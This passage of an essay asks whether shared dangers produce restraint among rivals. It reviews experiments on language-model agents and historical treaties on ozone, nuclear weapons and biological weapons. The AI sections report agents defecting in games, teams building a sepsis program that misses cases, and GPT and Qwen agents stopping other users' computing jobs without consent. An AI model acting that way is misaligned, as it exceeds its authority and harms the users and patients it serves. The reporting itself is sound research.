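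At a 10% risk, the figure was 64%. The difference is small and only just statistically significant. The researchers ran the three versions at different times, adding the 10% version later, and South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10% but 23% at 60%, so the risk level may not explain the difference.

Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict unsafe play either. Before the race, each player had shown their attitude by picking one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very uncertain one.

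The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analyses, the effect applied when both players had just chosen safe, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's first move. All these analyses were exploratory and can't show that one player's move caused the other's.

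The study doesn't test a shared loss, because the setback hits only a winner who took risks. A company's recklessness endangers only its own earnings. This gives players a reason for restraint, since a company that lets a reckless rival win keeps what it has earned. A shared loss would remove that reason, because the setback would destroy both companies' earnings.

The stakes were also low, with 59 units worth £1.18. Still, the experiment suggests that people in a race may pay more attention to what their rival does than to a stated level of danger, even when they would bear the loss themselves.

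### AI models in the same race

People are starting to delegate decisions to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, so how these agents compete matters too. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development, next to the human figures from the second round on.

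| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk grew, while the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is what the joint payoffs favour. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option in only 22% of the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

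GPT-5.4 nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but for different reasons. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. People also differed from one another much more than copies of any one AI model did.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17% of the time. Much stronger models would probably do better, but a model that can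 repeat the rules of a race may not be taking the danger into account when it moves.

The same small model's choices also depended on details that should have made no difference. The researchers presented the game through several stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe.

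Wording had a large effect on newer models too. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, using a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 nano, the increase was 98 points, while raising the actual maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed its play by one point.

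This is very different from the human result, where attitudes to risk predicted almost nothing. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because the researchers measured people's existing attitudes but assigned attitudes to the models. A model given a description of a bold executive may simply treat it as an instruction to be bold.

### Familiar games in realistic stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn risks from a public catalogue of AI dangers into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played both sides.

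The 15 models made the choice that would give the two players the highest total payoff 61% of the time. None of them is among the latest models. They differed in how often they cooperated, and the table shows the rates for some of them.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
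| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Of these four models, only Gemini 3 Flash played much as theory predicts for a self-interested player that trusts the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. A shared loss large enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt might therefore make some models less cooperative. This is a guess, because the two games also used different stories.

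The scenarios describe outcomes in words. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs, the share of choices that were best for the pair fell by about 11 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the story and gave only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The numbers make explicit both the loss from joint defection and the temptation to defect. Without the story, the models also have no soldiers or patients to consider.

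The researchers also told six of the models that the players had access to an institution, such as a mediator or a binding contract. The mediator, a trusted third party who privately recommends an action to each player, worked best. It raised the share of choices that were best for the pair by 31 points, while contracts raised it by only 3.

In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Models that learned that the other driver would swerve often went straight. A promise of restraint therefore invites the other player to take advantage in Chicken, although it is reassuring in a stag hunt. These institutions existed only as text in the prompt, so the results show how models respond to being offered a mediator, not how well a real one would work.

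### Telling agents what they could all lose

The most direct test of whether a shared loss changes how agents behave is an older simulation, GovSim. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five AI agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, but if each takes 12, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and none of the agents can fish again.

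Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the resource, and many ruined it in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for a full year in 53% of runs across this scenario and similar ones with a pasture and a polluted river. Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21%. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents that had already been cooperating, the share of successful runs fell to 33%.

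Piatti and colleagues then gave agents a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone acted as they did. This idea, called universalization, comes from research on how people make moral judgments. Agents with the hint sustained the resource significantly longer. In a later replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the hint made no difference to the Llama-2 models or to Qwen-2.5-7B, which may have been too weak to use it.

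The hint might work by giving agents a reason to care about the group, or just by supplying some of the reasoning they would otherwise have to do themselves. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches, which favours the second explanation. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the simulation to study coordination, leaves the hint out to test whether agents can do this reasoning unaided.

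The hint also assumes that the players will act alike, which is nearly true in GovSim but not among real rivals. Five copies of one model with the same instructions are quite likely to make the same choice, so each has good reason to ask what would happen if they all took more. A company can't assume that its competitors will slow down just because it does. In GT-HarmBench, too, models did about 6 points worse against different models than against copies of themselves.

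Newer models still often fail to manage shared resources. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and permanently dropped out if it ran short. Even when fish were plentiful, every agent in a group survived all 12 rounds only 52.5% of the time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

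Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With plenty of fish, this raised survival to 75%, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could barely feed five agents, survival was 5% with or without laws. When it couldn't feed all five, survival was 2.5% with laws and zero without.

In that last case, a group without reserves could avoid starvation only by having fewer members. The agents proposed laws to expel someone, but they almost never passed one that named the victim. In a controlled test with a single expulsion law, agents approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would take effect only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when agents could read the full program.

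Rehm also compared information about the loss with other kinds of persuasion. Agents voted on a law that removed one named agent, and Rehm varied a short note on the ballot. Most notes that only gave information, including one that explained the shortage of fish, barely changed the vote. Notes about duty to the community made agents much more willing to approve their own removal. Approval ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note.

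That range appeared only under severe scarcity. When fish were plentiful, approval of self-removal varied by no more than nine points across the same notes. The appeal to duty therefore had a large effect only when there was a real shortage, and explaining the shortage had little effect without the appeal. Giving up one's place in the group is a much greater sacrifice than slowing down in a race, so these percentages don't apply to restraint.

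Telling an agent about a shared loss can change what it does, most clearly when the message includes a step of reasoning the agent would have missed. But descriptions of the agent's character or duties have changed its behavior much more, and facts about the loss have sometimes had no effect. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how companies and governments would respond to danger, since nobody can make a rival government cautious by adding a sentence to its instructions. Companies that deploy AI agents can, however, change their own agents' instructions, so how much restraint those agents show in a real competition will probably depend heavily on what their operators tell them.

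### Why groups of agents do worse

Agents can also fail to prevent harm when they are on the same side and know about the danger. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

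In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only 3 points worse than the single agent, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

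The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was weaker in the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to improve the teams. The table shows the estimated gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team and averaged over five Claude models.

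| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety document for everyone | 15 points |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Of these, the safety document comes closest to telling everyone about the danger. It helped somewhat by making individual agents more cautious, but it didn't make them test the program more often. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't reliable either. Putting one agent in charge and letting it change anyone's work was more effective. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The agents weren't rivals, so competition can't explain the failures, and a danger that concerns everyone can go unaddressed simply because no one has been assigned to deal with it.

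*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to rivalry by giving each agent a different user to serve. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. In larger groups, many agents never did anything. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

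The GPT and Qwen agents also took resources from other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good result for the group doesn't prove that its members cooperated.

More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Claude Opus 5 agents successfully booked urgent patients 81% of the time when they could share only patient notes and the calendar, but 70% of the time when they could also send messages. When facts about a patient arrived in several separate calls and the Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, so missing information was often not the problem.

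The most effective change in the clinic was adding plain instructions, including not to put off urgent patients and to act on information from another caller. This raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single Opus 5 agent. The agents already had the facts they needed, and the instructions explained how to use those facts.

When agents placed group orders or bookings, messages often arrived too late. One user's request nearly always reached the agent that completed the order, but the agent had it in view in only 47% to 67% of cases when it acted. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

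These settings involved only waste and disappointed users, not a common disaster. For rivals, the choice of remedy also depends on who has the power to impose it. In the computing task, adding an agent to direct the others improved results, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups that form on their own may have no such leader. Competing companies would have to accept an outside authority to direct them. They would give up much less under a rule that everyone must read the others' messages before acting, because each side would still decide what to do.

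## Rival states: ozone, nuclear weapons and biological weapons

Governments, like those agents, have no leader above them who can assign the job of preventing a disaster, but they have sometimes prevented one by treaty. The agreements on the ozone layer and on medium-range nuclear missiles did most of what they were meant to do. The agreement on biological weapons didn't stop the Soviet Union from secretly building the largest programme of such weapons in history.

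### Ozone, from a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer, whichever country released the CFCs.

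Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and countries with different stakes drew different conclusions. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and how the US government banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978. European governments considered the science too speculative to act on. Britain, home of the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries, earned much of its foreign exchange from CFC exports.

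The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer. In *There's Money in the Air*, their study of the company, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. Production had moved to foreign competitors that were not bound by it.

Belief in the danger then weakened. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences put the expected ozone loss at 2–4%, below earlier estimates of 10–15%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Some American negotiators said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

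In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it. The discovery changed the politics of ozone before they had settled the question. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the image of a hole attracted public attention in a way that a declining trend could not have.

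The United States entered the next negotiations asking for a 95% cut in CFCs, while the Europeans wanted a freeze. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal settled on a 50% cut by 1998.

### Whose science the rivals believed

European officials had some reason to distrust American warnings. The United States had already banned most aerosols, so in 1983 it was asking others to accept a burden it already bore. The European Community also suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes. The warnings were easy to dismiss as scaremongering because American companies might profit from them.

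Joint scientific assessments offered a way around this problem. In 1986, a group organised by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published an unusually detailed review concluding that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran their own analysis with models similar to those in an earlier report by the same organisation. They found significant losses under almost every scenario, and in September DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits.

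The evidence became much stronger after the treaty. Research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic hole, which tied the loss to chlorine. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that ozone had already fallen over the northern hemisphere too, by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter.

DuPont changed its position within days. On 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, had written to US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that the company now considered the treaty's 50% cut too weak. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont could hardly treat the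 report as the work of its opponents.

The panel's report came out six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, although Sunstein lists it among the assessments that prepared the way for the agreement. It better explains what happened in London in 1990, when governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and the European Community, once the main obstacle, pushed for a clear timetable.

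### Substitutes, sanctions and national interest

Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont expected CFC substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs, and that this was part of their appeal. The old chemicals had become barely profitable. The substitutes would be hard to make, so fewer companies could compete and margins would be higher. Customers could afford them because the chemical made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. These findings contradict a popular explanation for the treaty's success, that cheap substitutes made it easy.

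DuPont's managers insisted that science alone drove the 1988 decision. One manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already worked out in 1986 that its future lay with the substitutes, and knew that the panel's findings would lead to faster regulation.

But profit alone doesn't explain the timing. In 1980, when the American government proposed extending the ban beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise a lobby against it. Customers would not buy the more expensive substitutes while CFCs were legal, and governments would not ban CFCs unless they believed them dangerous. DuPont could therefore make money from substitutes only once others took the shared loss seriously.

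Trade restrictions probably explain why almost every country eventually joined. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also restricted trade in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country loses little by staying out of such a treaty when few others have joined, but a lot once most of its trading partners have, so each country's best choice depends on what the others do, as in a stag hunt. The restrictions also protected members' companies from competitors who might move production abroad, which DuPont had warned about. But the restrictions can't explain why the first large producers wanted a treaty.

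Poorer countries needed more than the threat of lost trade. They had contributed little to the problem, and Sunstein notes that skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so some countries had much less to lose. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them pay for it.

Sunstein's explanation is that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. The table shows what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected in the late 1980s, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

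| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |

On these figures, every dollar the United States spent acting alone would have returned roughly $65 in benefits. Restraint was its best choice whatever other countries did, so it didn't face a prisoner's dilemma. It still wanted a treaty because, as the rows on ozone show, acting alone would have delayed the damage by some decades, but by 2100 the damage would have been almost as great, since other countries' emissions were growing.

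The EPA may have had an interest in estimating large benefits, and its estimates depend on skin cancer deaths projected as far ahead as 2165. But President Reagan's economic advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and their study helped settle a dispute within his administration. A commenter on Sunstein's paper objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* that national totals don't always drive national policy. The ozone case partly supports this objection, since the positions of DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries mattered a great deal on both sides of the Atlantic.

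The national-interest explanation is largely consistent with the shared-loss explanation, because the benefits in the table are an estimate of America's portion of that loss. That estimate depended on the science. More importantly, the rivals had little to give up. Making more refrigerant would not have made any country dominant, so a moderately credible danger was enough to outweigh the gain from continuing production.

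Cooperation was harder to achieve on climate change, where it cost more. In 1997, governments agreed in Kyoto to limit greenhouse gases, but the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against such a deal, and the United States never ratified it. Influential analyses at the time found that the United States would lose on balance even if every country complied. Sunstein suggests that, on those figures, complying would not have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had led every other country to comply. China and India had no obligation to cut emissions. European governments, which had been cautious about ozone, now led the call for action. Maxwell and Briscoe note that the costs of the ozone treaty were spread thinly across many users, whereas those of climate policy would fall heavily on particular industries. As in the laboratory games with an uncertain threshold, no one could say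 exactly how large a cut in emissions would be enough.

### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

A nuclear war between the superpowers would have been a shared loss on a far larger scale. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy on 26 October is some of the best evidence that fear of a common disaster influenced a leader. Khrushchev compared the crisis to a knotted rope and warned that "the more the two of us pull, the tighter that knot will be tied". He wrote that he had been through two wars and that neither government would be able to stop this one once it began.

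The letter also shows why fear was not enough to settle the matter. Khrushchev insisted the missiles were defensive, arguing that the same cannon can defend a border or clear the way for an attack. This illustrates what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe. Kennedy could not check Khrushchev's intentions, so in his reply the next day he demanded that work on the bases stop and that the missiles be made inoperable under United Nations supervision.

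Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy ended the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Cuba refused to let inspectors in, so American ships and aircraft checked the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters.

Fear of war helped to end the crisis, but it doesn't explain the terms by itself. The United States had many more long-range missiles and overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba, so Khrushchev had good reason to back down even if he expected only a smaller war. He also gained protection for Cuba, which he said he wanted. A leader who wants a compromise has reason to emphasise the horror of the alternative, so the language of his letter is weaker evidence of fear than his decision to pull back, which damaged his reputation.

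The following June, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a direct communications link, the hotline. Diplomats had discussed the idea since 1954. According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on nuclear disarmament, the crisis finally prompted the governments to act. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. Because the hotline cost little and gave neither side an advantage, the governments needed only enough fear to stop putting it off.

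A ban on nuclear tests was harder because the two sides disagreed about verification. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy, and the United States feared that small tests would go unnoticed without them. In July 1963, Khrushchev proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, explains that this limit would avoid the dispute over inspections. Other countries could detect explosions in those places from a distance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in August.

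Test ban negotiations had been going on for eight years by 1963, and public worry about radioactive fallout had already led both superpowers to suspend testing from 1958 to 1961. The Cuban crisis may explain why they reached agreement in 1963, but the demand for a ban came before it. Each government was also protecting its own population from its own tests, as the United States later protected its population from its own CFCs.

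The rivals gave up only the kinds of nuclear test that they could check for and could do without. France and China stayed outside the treaty, and both rivals went on testing underground. Some of these tests leaked radioactive dust across borders. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), American officials privately considered Soviet leaks "technical violations", but the two governments had an informal understanding not to accuse each other in public. This understanding kept small breaches from destroying the agreement.

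The same crisis also encouraged an arms race. Soviet leaders could learn from Cuba that nuclear war was terrifyingly close, but also that the weaker side has to back down. The Soviet Union had a few dozen long-range missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by the end of the decade.

### From the fears of 1983 to the missile treaty

By 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In November, NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been serious. Some historians now doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

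Reagan's diary gives fairly direct evidence that the events of 1983 affected him. He wrote that a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had left him depressed. In another entry, he wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that Americans ought to tell them nobody was planning one. In January 1984, he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech.

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most severe when leaders don't realise that their own weapons frighten others. He quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson assuring the Senate in 1949 that only a country planning aggression could object to NATO. A leader who thinks this way treats the other side's fear as evidence that it plans to attack. By late 1983, Reagan had evidently begun to take Soviet fear seriously.

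But fear did not produce cooperation at first. In November 1983, the same month as Able Archer, the first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range weapons. The talks resumed only in 1985, which suggests that the danger of war was not enough on its own to bring the rivals together.

In a December 1983 paper in *Science*, Carl Sagan and other scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures and ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect they called nuclear winter. In the simple race model, this raised the loss from acting alone, because a country that destroyed all its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack might still starve.

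Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions with their own models. Other researchers soon predicted a milder effect, although more advanced climate models have since supported the prediction of severe cooling. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said many years later that the research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to act. By contrast, the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for the Reagan administration's existing policies, including missile defence. Each side could fit the warning of a shared loss into what it already wanted to do.

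In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction and were stationed permanently outside one missile factory in each country.

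Several things had changed by then besides the fear of war. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military. He had also replaced a generation of older leaders and needed a calmer international climate for his reforms. Reagan's standing had suffered from the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, and he needed a success. He had proposed the treaty's central idea, eliminating these missiles, in 1981, before the scare, when many people assumed the Soviet Union would never accept.

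Each explanation has a weakness. Medium-range missiles made up a small part of Soviet military spending, so getting rid of them did little directly for the economy. Fear of nuclear war had stayed roughly the same for decades, so it can't by itself explain a sudden change. The new leadership fits the timing best, although Gorbachev's own fear of nuclear war may have been part of what made him different. The most reasonable conclusion is that the danger gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement, while economics and domestic politics help explain why they could reach one in 1987 and not in 1983.

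### Cooperating without trust

The missile treaty did not require Reagan and Gorbachev to trust each other, and Jervis's essay, written nine years earlier, helps explain why. He argues that states can cooperate most easily when being cheated would do them little harm but a complete breakdown of cooperation would do them great harm. A state in that position can wait to see what its rival does instead of racing to arm in case the rival does.

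Nuclear weapons can create this situation. Jervis argues that if each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to match every new weapon the other builds. He estimates that deterring a direct attack on the United States costs less than 1% of national income. In 1987, both sides kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hidden medium-range missiles would have been embarrassing but would not have decided a war.

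Jervis also argues that rivals are safer when they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that wants only to protect itself can then do so without alarming others, and one that starts building offensive weapons reveals its intentions early. He admits that the distinction is often unclear, since even anti-aircraft missiles can protect an advancing army. But some weapons are plainly more threatening than others. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, which made Soviet leaders fear that they might not be able to respond. Removing such missiles made both sides less worried about a first strike.

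Verification partly made up for the lack of trust in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American negotiators had demanded very broad rights of inspection, but when Gorbachev was willing to accept intrusive checks, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own factories and reduced their demands. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

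### The treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons are a less encouraging example of cooperation without trust. In November 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft banned research and provided for inspections, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

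A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. The whole network had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, and some of its factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year of an order.

The United States could accept a treaty without inspectors because being cheated seemed unlikely to be disastrous. Its officials thought biological weapons had little military use, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Jervis recommends this kind of security, but it also gave the Americans less reason to insist on verification.

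The Soviet decision is harder to explain because most of the documents are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, infers several motives from interviews with former weapons scientists and other sources. One was distrust, as many Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped and suspected them of moving the work to universities and private companies. The security services told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

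The United States was unusually open about giving up its biological weapons. Journalists watched it destroy its stockpile, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation a former weapons laboratory that was being converted for cancer research. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. Showing one laboratory could not prove that there was no secret one elsewhere, so even genuine restraint was hard to demonstrate.

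Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the American programme was continuing in secret. Soviet intelligence never found such a programme. Leitenberg calls the deception incomprehensibly foolish, but concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the Soviet decision.

Science politics also mattered, because Soviet biology had fallen behind and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. According to former colleagues, he said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme and had to defend it against officers who thought it was useless. Both men had reasons to exaggerate the American threat, and secrecy left few people able to contradict them.

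Soviet leaders may not have seen biological weapons as a shared danger. Some of the scientists Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was a likely target, and he reasons that planners would have had to avoid contagious diseases that could spread from there to neighbouring countries. Planners who can choose a less contagious germ may believe that they can confine the harm to the enemy.

The Soviet Union had evidence that it could not always contain the agents it was developing. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in the city. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. A serious accident did not lead to restraint when the people in charge could conceal its cause.

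Western governments suspected the programme existed, but its full extent emerged only after defections (Chas 2022). The director of a major Soviet laboratory fled to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

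Gorbachev had accepted inspectors at Soviet missile bases in 1987, so his general attitude to the West can't explain why he kept the biological weapons programme secret. Missiles are large, and inspectors can count them. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and no inspector had a right to enter. Admitting to the programme would also have meant admitting to years of lies, at a time when his hold on power was weakening. In 1992, his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, but the talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996.

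Western governments had more success when they offered money. They paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which let foreigners visit and confirm that the work was legitimate. Foreigners made no such visits to the military laboratories, and three were still closed to them when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

The lack of verification did not cause the Soviet programme, which the leadership approved before signing the treaty. The leadership would probably have refused a treaty with serious inspections, as it had refused inspections for nuclear tests. But the lack of inspections made cheating much less risky and left both sides' suspicions untested for nearly twenty years. Even good inspections might have missed a small programme, but they would have had a better chance of finding one with dozens of facilities.

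### The trouble with famous cases

Researchers tend to study these episodes because they ended in dramatic success or betrayal. Less is known about dangers that rivals recognised, discussed and then ignored. A better study would list shared dangers without regard to outcome, then compare how often rivals restrained themselves. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether the Montreal Protocol is typical.

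The nuclear record also makes fear look more reliable than it may be, because every crisis available for study is one that people survived. If the Cuban crisis had ended in war, there might be no historians left to study it. Secret violations bias the record in the same direction. A historian in 1988 might well have counted the biological weapons treaty as a success, because a treaty looks successful until someone discovers the cheating.

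Three cases are also too few to separate half a dozen possible causes, particularly because the United States played a leading part in all of them and the Soviet Union in two. Leaders' explanations don't establish which causes mattered, since Gorbachev and DuPont's managers both had reasons to prefer the account that they had simply listened to the science.

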